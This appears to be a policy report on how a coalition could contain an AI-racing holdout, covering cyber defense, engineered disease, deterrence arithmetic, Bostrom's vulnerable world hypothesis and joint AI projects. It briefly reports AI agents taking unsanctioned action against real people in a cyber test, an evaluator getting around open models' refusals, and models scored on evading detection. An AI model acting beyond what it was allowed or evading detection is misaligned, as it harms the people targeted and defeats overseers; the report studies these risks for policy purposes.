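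### A head start of a few months

Developers have tried to give defenders more time by letting them use the strongest models first. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which reportedly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 Cyber model only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

This head start ends when someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best published models of mid-2026 matched private ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The published models were also cheaper to run, and AISI easily got around the few refusals it met. Haigh expects published models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

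Four months is enough to install an existing patch, even at a company that takes 60 days, but not if the maintainers haven't written one. Writing and testing patches may therefore be the coalition's best use of early access, since it has already found far more vulnerabilities than it can handle.

Early access helps most against a small importer, which has to wait for published models or steal private ones. A great power with its own developers might have a comparable model sooner, and if the holdout were the leading developer, the coalition's defenders would have to wait. A coalition that froze its own AI development would also stop giving its defenders better tools, while the holdout kept improving its attacks.

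### Engineered diseases

A coalition defending against an engineered disease would have to protect whole populations, including people in countries that never joined it. It is unclear how much AI increases this danger. Frontier models far surpass PhD-level experts on AISI's biology questions, but AISI cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in the laboratory as an experienced researcher. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models might shorten one important step in genetic engineering from weeks to days.

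Hong and colleagues tested the practical effect in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some of the novices had help from AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size.

The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it had so few successes that a trial of its size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The result also has little bearing on what a holdout government could do, because a state could employ trained biologists.

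One defense is to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known threats and check who the customer is. This mostly requires software and legal obligations, so a coalition could introduce it fairly quickly. But nearly every supplier has to take part, because a refused customer can try another supplier. Screening works best against individuals and small groups, because a state outside the coalition could make its own DNA.

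Developers can also remove dangerous data before training AI models for biology. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for published protein models, though further training might undo it.

If prevention fails, early detection gives defenders more time to respond. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travelers. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak 30 days earlier means finding it at about a thousandth of the size. A vaccine would probably still come too late to stop the first wave. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from published genome to authorization, which was exceptionally fast. At a three-day doubling time, a disease could in principle spread from one person to everyone in about 100 days, although real outbreaks slow down as fewer people remain to infect.

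Protective equipment can work against a disease that nobody has identified, provided people already have it. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect five others, and that a respirator prevents 90% of infections when the person at risk wears one. If people wear respirators during a share c of risky contacts, each case leads to

5 × (1 − 0.9c)

new cases. The outbreak shrinks when this number falls below one, which requires c to exceed 89%. That is demanding, since people have to eat, sleep and care for the sick. If each person would normally infect ten others, even constant use would barely stop the outbreak, and buildings would need air filtration too.

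Partial protection against a pathogen still helps, because preventing one infection also prevents those it would have caused. An organization that patches 89% of its machines may get no such benefit if an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Reusable respirators for eight billion people would cost $240 billion at an assumed $30 each, which a large coalition could afford. But the coalition would have to make and distribute them before an attack, and a holdout could choose when to attack.

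Respirators and air filters also threaten nobody, so a coalition can stockpile them openly and share them with the holdout's population. Vaccines are more ambiguous, because a government that quietly vaccinated its troops against a disease that didn't exist in nature might be preparing to release it.

### Outbuilding the attacker

Drexler argues that a coalition that built far more than its rivals could defend itself even with technology that favored attackers unit for unit, so he rejects labels such as "defense-dominant". In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he writes that mass deployment of defenses, combined with verification, could neutralize existing weapons and prevent the deployment of new ones. He thinks the transition might take years rather than decades, and possibly only months.

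In the missile model, the spending advantage the coalition needs depends on the price of interceptors. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, a coalition that spends nine times as much as the holdout can fire nine interceptors at each missile, and only about two missiles in 1,000 get through. If interceptors cost three times as much as missiles, it can fire only three at each missile and should expect 125 in 1,000 to get through. With a hundred times the holdout's spending, it could fire 33 of the expensive interceptors at each missile and would almost certainly stop them all.

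Drexler is therefore right, at least in this model, that enough scale can overcome unfavorable costs, but a ninefold majority isn't enough. The coalition would need a head start. If automated factories let both sides double their military output every year, the coalition could turn a ninefold advantage into a hundredfold one by starting about three and a half years earlier. If output doubled every month, it would need a head start of about three and a half months. During that time, the coalition would remain vulnerable to the weapons the holdout already had.

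The coalition would also have to know what to build. Drexler himself argues that nobody in an AI arms race can confidently predict what weapons their rivals might develop. He uses this uncertainty as a reason not to seek domination, but it is equally a problem for a coalition trying to mass-produce defenses against those weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that before the First World War most analysts failed to recognize how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense.

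Garfinkel and Dafoe think competition in drone swarms might be easier to forecast, because it may depend mainly on how many drones each side has. They imagine swarms eventually growing to billions of drones, and this growth would again help attackers first and defenders later. A coalition could shorten its own dangerous period by building drones faster than the holdout.

A huge defensive program could also look like preparation for an attack. A factory that makes defensive drones can probably make offensive ones, and interceptors that block a holdout's missiles would also protect the coalition from retaliation if it struck first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972, partly because such defenses could weaken the other side's deterrent. A nuclear-armed holdout would have the same worry about Drexler's plan, even if the coalition had no intention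 of attacking.

Drexler's remedy is verification that reassures a rival without exposing sensitive information. The coalition might let the holdout's inspectors count its interceptors and check what its factories make. But the coalition could still convert the factories later, and an inspector who learned how the defenses worked might learn how to defeat them. Drexler's plan is for a coordinated transition among rivals who have come to see cooperation as safer, so it offers less against a holdout that refuses to take part.

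### Accelerating defensive technology

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for speeding up technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease and more secure software.

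Buterin's argument is partly political. He holds that communities can govern themselves without a powerful protector when defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but may accept a strong central authority in exchange for safety when attack is easy. He is therefore wary of plans to make AI safe by putting it under a single organization's control. Defensive technology also has a practical advantage over denial, because the coalition doesn't need to know who the holdout is. For example, an air filter works the same way no matter who released the disease.

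The approach depends on telling defensive technology from offensive technology, which is easy for air filters and hard for tools that search software for flaws. Defenders also have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. If a coalition discovered a dangerous flaw in a million privately owned computers, it would generally need the owners' permission to fix them, while a holdout's AI could break into them without it.

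Speed is a more serious problem. Replacing insecure software and refitting buildings could take years, and companies often have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Buterin accepted part of this objection in a follow-up essay in 2025. If superintelligence might arrive soon, he wrote, governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two while people prepared. That would require the central coordination he had hoped defensive technology would make unnecessary.

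### Raising the chance of getting caught

Even a defense that can't stop an attack may discourage it by making the attacker likely to be caught. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalized a version of this idea with what they called a covert adversary, one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want anyone to find out. Suppose an attacker gains G if it escapes detection and suffers a loss L if it is caught, and that q is its chance of being caught. A risk-neutral attacker goes ahead only if

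(1 − q) × G > q × L

which means that q has to be below G/(G + L). If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the penalty equals the gain, the chance has to be 50%.

Longer attacks give defenders more chances to detect them. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried an independent 5% chance of discovery, a defender would catch the attacker 81% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since a method that hides one step may hide the next, but the calculation shows how a defender can miss most steps and still catch the attacker. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may be getting better at breaking into networks faster than at hiding. Neither of AISI's ranges tested evasion, because they had no human defenders.

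Investigators may detect an attack without learning who carried it out. If they could identify the culprit in only 30% of the attacks they detected, an 81% chance of detection would become a 24% chance of punishment. To deter an attack, the penalty would then have to be about three times the gain instead of a quarter of it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services on November 27, 2026, and soon confirmed a cyberattack, but IBTimes UK reported that the government had not disclosed who was responsible. Attribution may get harder as more attackers use the same published models, since their methods will no longer distinguish them. In a disease outbreak, investigators might first have to establish that someone had released the pathogen deliberately.

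Wrong accusations weaken deterrence too. If a third party could easily frame the holdout, the holdout might expect punishment whatever it did and see less reason to hold back. AI systems might also attack without any leader's order. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A threat of punishment might persuade a government to supervise its AI systems more closely, but it couldn't deter an attack the government didn't know its systems would make.

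The formula also holds only if an attacker loses its gain when caught. A spy who steals a trained model keeps the copy even if the victim identifies the thief. The theft is worthwhile whenever G exceeds q × L, so a penalty smaller than the gain can't deter it even if detection is certain. Sanctions may deter a small importer, but a nuclear-armed power can limit how far others retaliate.

Punishment matters least to a holdout that expects its attack to give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it expects that nobody will be able to punish it afterward. To deter such an attack, the coalition would have to be able to detect the preparations in time to respond, and the holdout would have to believe the coalition could do so.

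## The argument that one actor with an offensive advantage is enough

A coalition could outnumber a holdout, deny it chips and build strong defenses, and still lose everything if one attack got through. Bostrom examines the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

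### The vulnerable world hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing: states can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
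- Limited capacity for global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

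In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have kept the easy method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but they could never have collected all of them. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

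The danger depends on both how destructive a technology is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects someone would destroy civilization within a few years.

### Which type fits an AI racer

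Bostrom divides vulnerabilities into four types. This report adds the AI examples in the table for illustration, except for the developer that launches too early, which Bostrom mentions.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nukes | A cult uses a published model to design a pathogen |
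| Type-2a | Powerful actors have incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A developer launches an unsafe system to keep its lead |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Thousands of researchers publish small improvements that together make dangerous systems cheap |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even a well-coordinated world would take | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A joint project builds a superintelligence that it wrongly believes is safe |

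A holdout that wants to destroy civilization is part of the apocalyptic residual, and becomes a Type-1 danger once the means to do so are easy to get. One that wants to rule the world is a Type-2a danger, because it has an incentive to attack but must leave a world it can rule.

A state may also strike first out of fear. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and the other would have been helpless. Each government might then have attacked simply because it expected the other to. Reassurance could restrain a state that was afraid, but not one that wanted domination.

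A developer can endanger everyone without planning an attack. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo thermonuclear bomb in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the reaction. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had earlier worked on a more important question, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it couldn't.

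Bostrom combines the two episodes in an imaginary case he calls "Castle Bravissimo". Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait but feared that Hitler wouldn't.

A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure to go ahead would have been. Suppose the leaders gave Germany an even chance of building and testing a bomb within the ten years, and the Americans could have used that time to remove the risk from their own test. Going ahead would have carried a 1% risk of ending the world. Waiting would have carried a 0.5% risk from a German test and a 50% chance of a German nuclear monopoly. Going ahead would therefore have been the better choice if the leaders considered a German monopoly more than about 1% as bad as the end of the world, as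 they surely would have.

Bostrom classes this case as Type-2a, with a devastating harm that is only probable. He adds in a note that a race to superintelligence could work the same way if a leading developer had to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This fits an AI racer best because the developer would collect most of the gains, while everyone else would share the danger. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, nearly all of them people who never agreed to the risk.

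The hypothesis as Bostrom defines it does not cover a holdout that uses AI to take over the world without killing many people or damaging the economy, because such a takeover would fall below his threshold for devastation. A permanent tyranny might count under his stricter version, which concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to a holdout, the argument that one actor is enough has four premises:

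1. The holdout can reach a capability that could devastate or subdue everyone else.
2. Someone who has this capability will use it, or will risk setting off a disaster by accident.
3. Defenses can't reliably stop it.
4. One success is enough.

All four have to hold for the same technology at the same time. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and considers them independent, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion.

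### Whether the capability is within reach

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg estimated that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams.

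This evidence is about individuals and small groups, so it weakens the case for Type-1 dangers more than the case that an AI racer is dangerous. A holdout with its own data centers is more like a great power than a lone killer, and great powers have clearly become more destructive. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that they couldn't have driven humanity extinct in 1900 but could plausibly have threatened its survival by 1960.

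Past trends may also give little warning of a new technology. A chart of the power of bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He notes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. People's beliefs about it depend heavily on their training, since physicists and chemists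 have seen simple rules produce enormous surprises and economists mostly haven't.

By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes with its technologies and institutions. For example, Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said he knew a method for making a crude nuclear bomb, and that the method was too simple to describe safely. Terrorists haven't built one, probably because governments control the plutonium and enriched uranium they would need. Chip controls could similarly limit how many actors can build dangerous AI, even if the knowledge spread.

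Superintelligence could remove such obstacles. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that it might quickly uncover "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe, that people would otherwise take centuries to find or never find. He considers this a danger even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. But nobody knows whether such recipes exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that many extinction scenarios depend on capabilities that no one has demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise.

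### Why the number of actors matters

If N actors each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 200 actors at 1% a year each, this comes to 87% in a year. With five actors it is only 5%, though it would still reach 50% in about 14 years.

The total risk depends on whether the actors' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain weapon can't work, in which case nobody can cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it can, in which case each actor has a 2% chance of causing one each year. The average yearly risk per actor is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 200 actors causes a catastrophe in a year falls from 87% to 49%. Much of the uncertainty about AI similarly applies to all actors at once, so treating their risks as independent can exaggerate the total.

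Changing people's motives does little when there are many actors. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because a single remaining member could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A Type-2a danger may involve only a handful of actors, so persuading one or two of them could help a great deal. A coalition facing a few large AI developers is in the second situation, as long as advanced AI stays expensive.

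### The unilateralist's curse

Actors with good intentions can cause the same problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for all of them.

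In their model, a project has a true value V, and each of N actors estimates it with a random error. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four actors the chance is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%.

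Better information can weaken the curse. If the errors were half as large, the chance with 20 actors would fall from 97% to 37%. A coalition therefore has good reason to share evidence about AI risk with its rivals, even if it shares nothing else. But evidence that misled everyone in the same direction wouldn't help.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good become less willing to do so. They might pool their evidence, defer to a vote, or discount their own estimates of the action's value because the most optimistic estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model, the best policy for each of four actors is to go ahead only if its estimate is above 1.

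The curse also applies when one actor can block something that everyone else wants. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto an inspection, so the more reluctant of the two would decide whether it went ahead. The agreement would also let a member act against a suspected cheater without waiting for approval, which would leave that decision to the most alarmed member.

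*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't show unilateral action to be especially harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had followed the majority of those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons.

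Societies could usually correct a dissident's mistakes, so the historical record is a poor guide to actions that nobody can undo. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. An AI racer expects to profit personally, so it would go ahead on a less favorable estimate than the model's actors.

### If any superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI claim that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Their claim requires only that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence follow its operators' intentions, and that people couldn't stop it once it existed. It doesn't depend on weapons that favor attackers, or on anyone wanting to attack. If they are right, a coalition with 90% of the world's AI capability couldn't protect anyone by building its own superintelligence, because that system would kill everyone too.

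*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares’s book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that understood the danger would have no reason to race. They think people who expect defectors are imagining a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They agree that some government might be reckless enough to accept those odds, but think the true odds are far worse.

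A leader with a 95% chance of winning and a 5% chance of dying goes ahead unless dying would be at least 19 times as bad as winning would be good. If the odds were reversed, the leader would go ahead only if winning would be more than 19 times as good as dying would be bad. Several leaders might take the first gamble, but very few would take the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies, because its leaders don't want to die. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because North Korea held back only from using its weapons, not from building them, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account a superintelligence would become deadly when someone built it.

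A leader who wants to survive could still make this mistake by believing that their own engineers can control the system. The unilateralist's curse makes it likely that at least one leader will believe this. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might not understand the threat, so they want monitoring and enforcement as well as persuasion.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to pause, and suggests that the answer also depends on who is ahead. It uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is higher than the roughly 5% that experts typically give for human extinction because it includes outcomes such as permanently losing control to AI. If both countries consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In other cases, both would pause if they trusted each other, or only one has a reason to race. When they are nearly level,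 racing tends to be the only stable outcome.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would endanger its builder too, teaching a holdout how it works should make the holdout stop. But if superintelligence would obey its owner and provide unbeatable weapons, the same knowledge could make the holdout race harder. A coalition that isn't sure which is true can't rely on education alone.

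### How long defenses have to hold

A defense that works almost every time can still fail eventually. If a coalition stops 99% of attempts, its chance of stopping 69 in a row is 0.99^69, or about 50%. If it stops 99.9%, its chance of stopping every attempt falls to 50% after about 693 attempts.

Better defenses and fewer attackers reinforce each other. In the table, each actor has a 1% chance per year of making an attempt that would succeed if nobody stopped it.

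| Actors | Attempts stopped | Chance of a catastrophe each year | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 87% | 4 months |
| 200 | 90% | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 200 | 99% | 2% | 35 years |
| 5 | None | 5% | 14 years |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5% | 139 years |
| 5 | 99% | 0.05% | About 1,400 years |

A coalition that stops 99% of attempts has only a few decades before one succeeds if there are 200 actors, but probably centuries if there are five. Centuries might be long enough to develop better protection, so the argument is much weaker when a coalition has already used chip controls to keep the number of capable actors small.

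The calculation also assumes that the coalition never learns. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of missing an attempt, and learns enough from each attempt it stops to cut that chance by a twentieth of its current value. It would then have an 82% chance of stopping every attempt, however many there were. Attackers learn too, so the failure rate might not fall this steadily, or at all.

Repeated attempts are most plausible when the attacker loses little by failing, as with hacking. A holdout government that launched an open attack and failed would probably lose its data centers before it could try again. A developer running dangerous training experiments is more like the hacker, because each experiment that goes well looks like evidence that the next one is safe.

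Some defenses stop every attack. In the software-flaw model, a defender that reached saturation left no gaps for an attacker of any size to find. Bostrom likewise allows that a period of vulnerability ends if protection becomes affordable, but he warns that such protection may be impossible for some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

Nielsen compares the problem to fire. Societies protect themselves with safer materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn down a house. These protections cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, and societies developed them over a long time, after many fires. Superintelligence might create new threats faster than governments could respond.

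### Whether one success is enough

Sometimes devastation takes several successes. In the "easy nukes" case, no single bomber could devastate civilization, and the danger came from hundreds of people each destroying a city. If 200 actors each have a 1% chance of succeeding this year, the chance of devastation is 87% if one success is enough, but 5% if it takes at least five.

A contagious pathogen or an uncontrolled superintelligence could do more damage from a single release, because each can copy itself. But even a successful release isn't necessarily devastating. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and according to one historian, police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed dozens. Aum shows that groups with apocalyptic aims exist and can recruit scientists, but also that they can have a weapon and still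 fail to use it effectively.

A holdout that wants to rule also has to defeat every rival able to retaliate, and then keep control. One successful cyberattack wouldn't give it a decisive strategic advantage unless the attack disabled both the coalition's nuclear forces and its AI projects. A single event is therefore most likely to be enough when it is an accident, because an uncontrolled AI or pathogen could spread without its maker having to win a war.

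### The dangers of surveillance and world government

Bostrom concludes that stabilizing the world against every type of vulnerability would take both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

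He acknowledges that even an unused system of this kind would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance partly because it could make totalitarianism permanent.

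The arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to this danger too. If a global surveillance system had a 1% chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance of that happening within 69 years would be about 50%. Such a tyranny might be as hard to reverse as the catastrophe the system was supposed to prevent.

Hanson criticizes Bostrom for saying little about these costs. He thinks extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because people can imagine equally extreme ones in which strong government is the problem. Part of Bostrom's answer is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so a government that waited for proof could act too late.

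Nielsen is also reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedies, but he asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats without exposing anything else. Encryption already makes it possible to screen DNA orders without revealing their contents, and similar techniques could let inspectors verify nuclear warheads without learning how they work. Nielsen doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system this way. He wants to avoid relying on a trusted authority because it would be a single point of failure.

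While advanced AI still needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch data centers and chip factories, so a coalition doesn't need the Panopticon to deal with an AI racer. Bostrom also suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make Type-2a dangers worse, since governments have used control over their own populations to fight larger wars. But if algorithms improved until people could train a dangerous system on a home computer, the danger would become Type-1, and a coalition would have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the risk.

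Global governance is better suited to the case of a racing state, but it doesn't require a coalition. Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else would also suffice. A holdout could therefore use the vulnerable world hypothesis to justify racing, by claiming that someone has to take control before a more reckless actor destroys the world.

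## Developing advanced AI jointly

A coalition could remove that excuse by building advanced AI together in a project that no single state controls. MIRI's agreement would stop development, whereas a joint project would give members a share in it. That share would make joining more attractive, but the project would also create the technology the coalition fears and give many governments access to it.

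### Three models for a joint project

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modeled on the European particle physics laboratory, which twelve countries founded in 1954. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income and have one vote each. Its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed blueprint for an AI version in January 2025. EU countries would run the laboratory with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, at a cost of about €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Unlike CERN, it would keep its more sensitive research closed, because publishing a dangerous model would give it to every holdout.

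In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more exclusive arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Members would ban all other advanced development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal doesn't address whether governments would accept the ban or how they would enforce it, so it doesn't explain how to deal with a holdout.

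Forethought has suggested a more commercial model based on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Member countries voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the shares, but agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%. More than 100 countries eventually joined, but the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. In Forethought's AI version, the United States would lead a group of allies that included countries with key parts of the chip supply chain. Members would own the project jointly and agree not to train comparable models elsewhere.

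| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU countries and trusted partners | Every country that signs | The United States and allies, then others |
| Control of the models | A laboratory that answers to its members | The consortium alone | Shareholders, with the largest vote for the United States |
| Benefits | Research and models for public services and companies | Equitable shares for signatories | Revenue and access for shareholders |
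| Security | Closed for sensitive work, open for the rest | Very high throughout | High, to protect weights and research secrets |
| Non-members | Free to build their own AI | Subject to a worldwide ban | Can buy in, or get benefits for not racing |

### Staying ahead and keeping members

The European laboratory would struggle to stay ahead of other developers. By Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, a quarter of the American share. The laboratory's whole three-year budget would buy a little over a million H100s at the 2025 price, about 6% of the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. With so few chips, it couldn't contain a leading developer, though it could do valuable safety research.

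A U.S.-led project could draw on as much as 90% of the world's AI computing power if China alone stayed out, although American companies own most of it and would have to give it up. MAGIC's lead depends entirely on its ban. If the United States refused to sign, the consortium would have at most 28% of the computing power and no way to enforce its monopoly.

Countries may also prefer to let others do the work. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a country, and the money and independence it would give up by joining are worth 30. If 80 of the 100 comes from safer AI, which protects everyone, the country gets 80 by staying out and 70 by joining. If 60 comes from safety and 40 from models and revenue that only members receive, it gets 60 by staying out and still gets 70 by joining. A country therefore gains by joining only if the benefits reserved for members are worth more than what it gives up.

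Reserving more benefits for members also gives an excluded country more reason to build its own AI. The coalition loses only a contribution if a free-rider builds nothing, but it could lose everything if the free-rider races. Forethought's idea of rewarding outsiders that don't race is useful here because it gives countries a reason not to race even if they don't join.

A member that leaves can take copied models and everything its scientists have learned. Suppose it leaves with the project's best model, and its algorithms then become 1.7 times as efficient each year in isolation, while the project's become 3 times as efficient. After one year the project's algorithms are only 1.8 times as efficient as the leaver's, and after two years 3.1 times. If the project has paused for safety, the leaver's algorithms become the best in the world almost immediately. Members could reduce the danger by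 spreading data centers among several countries, so that no one country hosts enough chips to continue alone. They could also divide the key that decrypts the models, so that using a model requires several governments' consent.

The strongest member of a joint project may be the one that leaves. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. The British used what their scientists remembered and tested their own bomb in 1952. If the United States left a joint AI project, it would also take most of the chips.

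### Theft, power and delay

A joint project gives thieves a single target that holds the best model in the world, but separate projects aren't necessarily safer. If nine projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing a model to thieves in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 37%. A single project might be easier to guard, but its staff would come from many countries. If each of 20 member governments added an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%, which would remove most of the advantage over separate projects.

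A project with a monopoly on superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage over its own members. Its director, staff or host government might use the models to take control. Dividing the decryption key among members would help only while those members remained independent of one another. This danger is greatest with MAGIC, because nobody outside it could compete.

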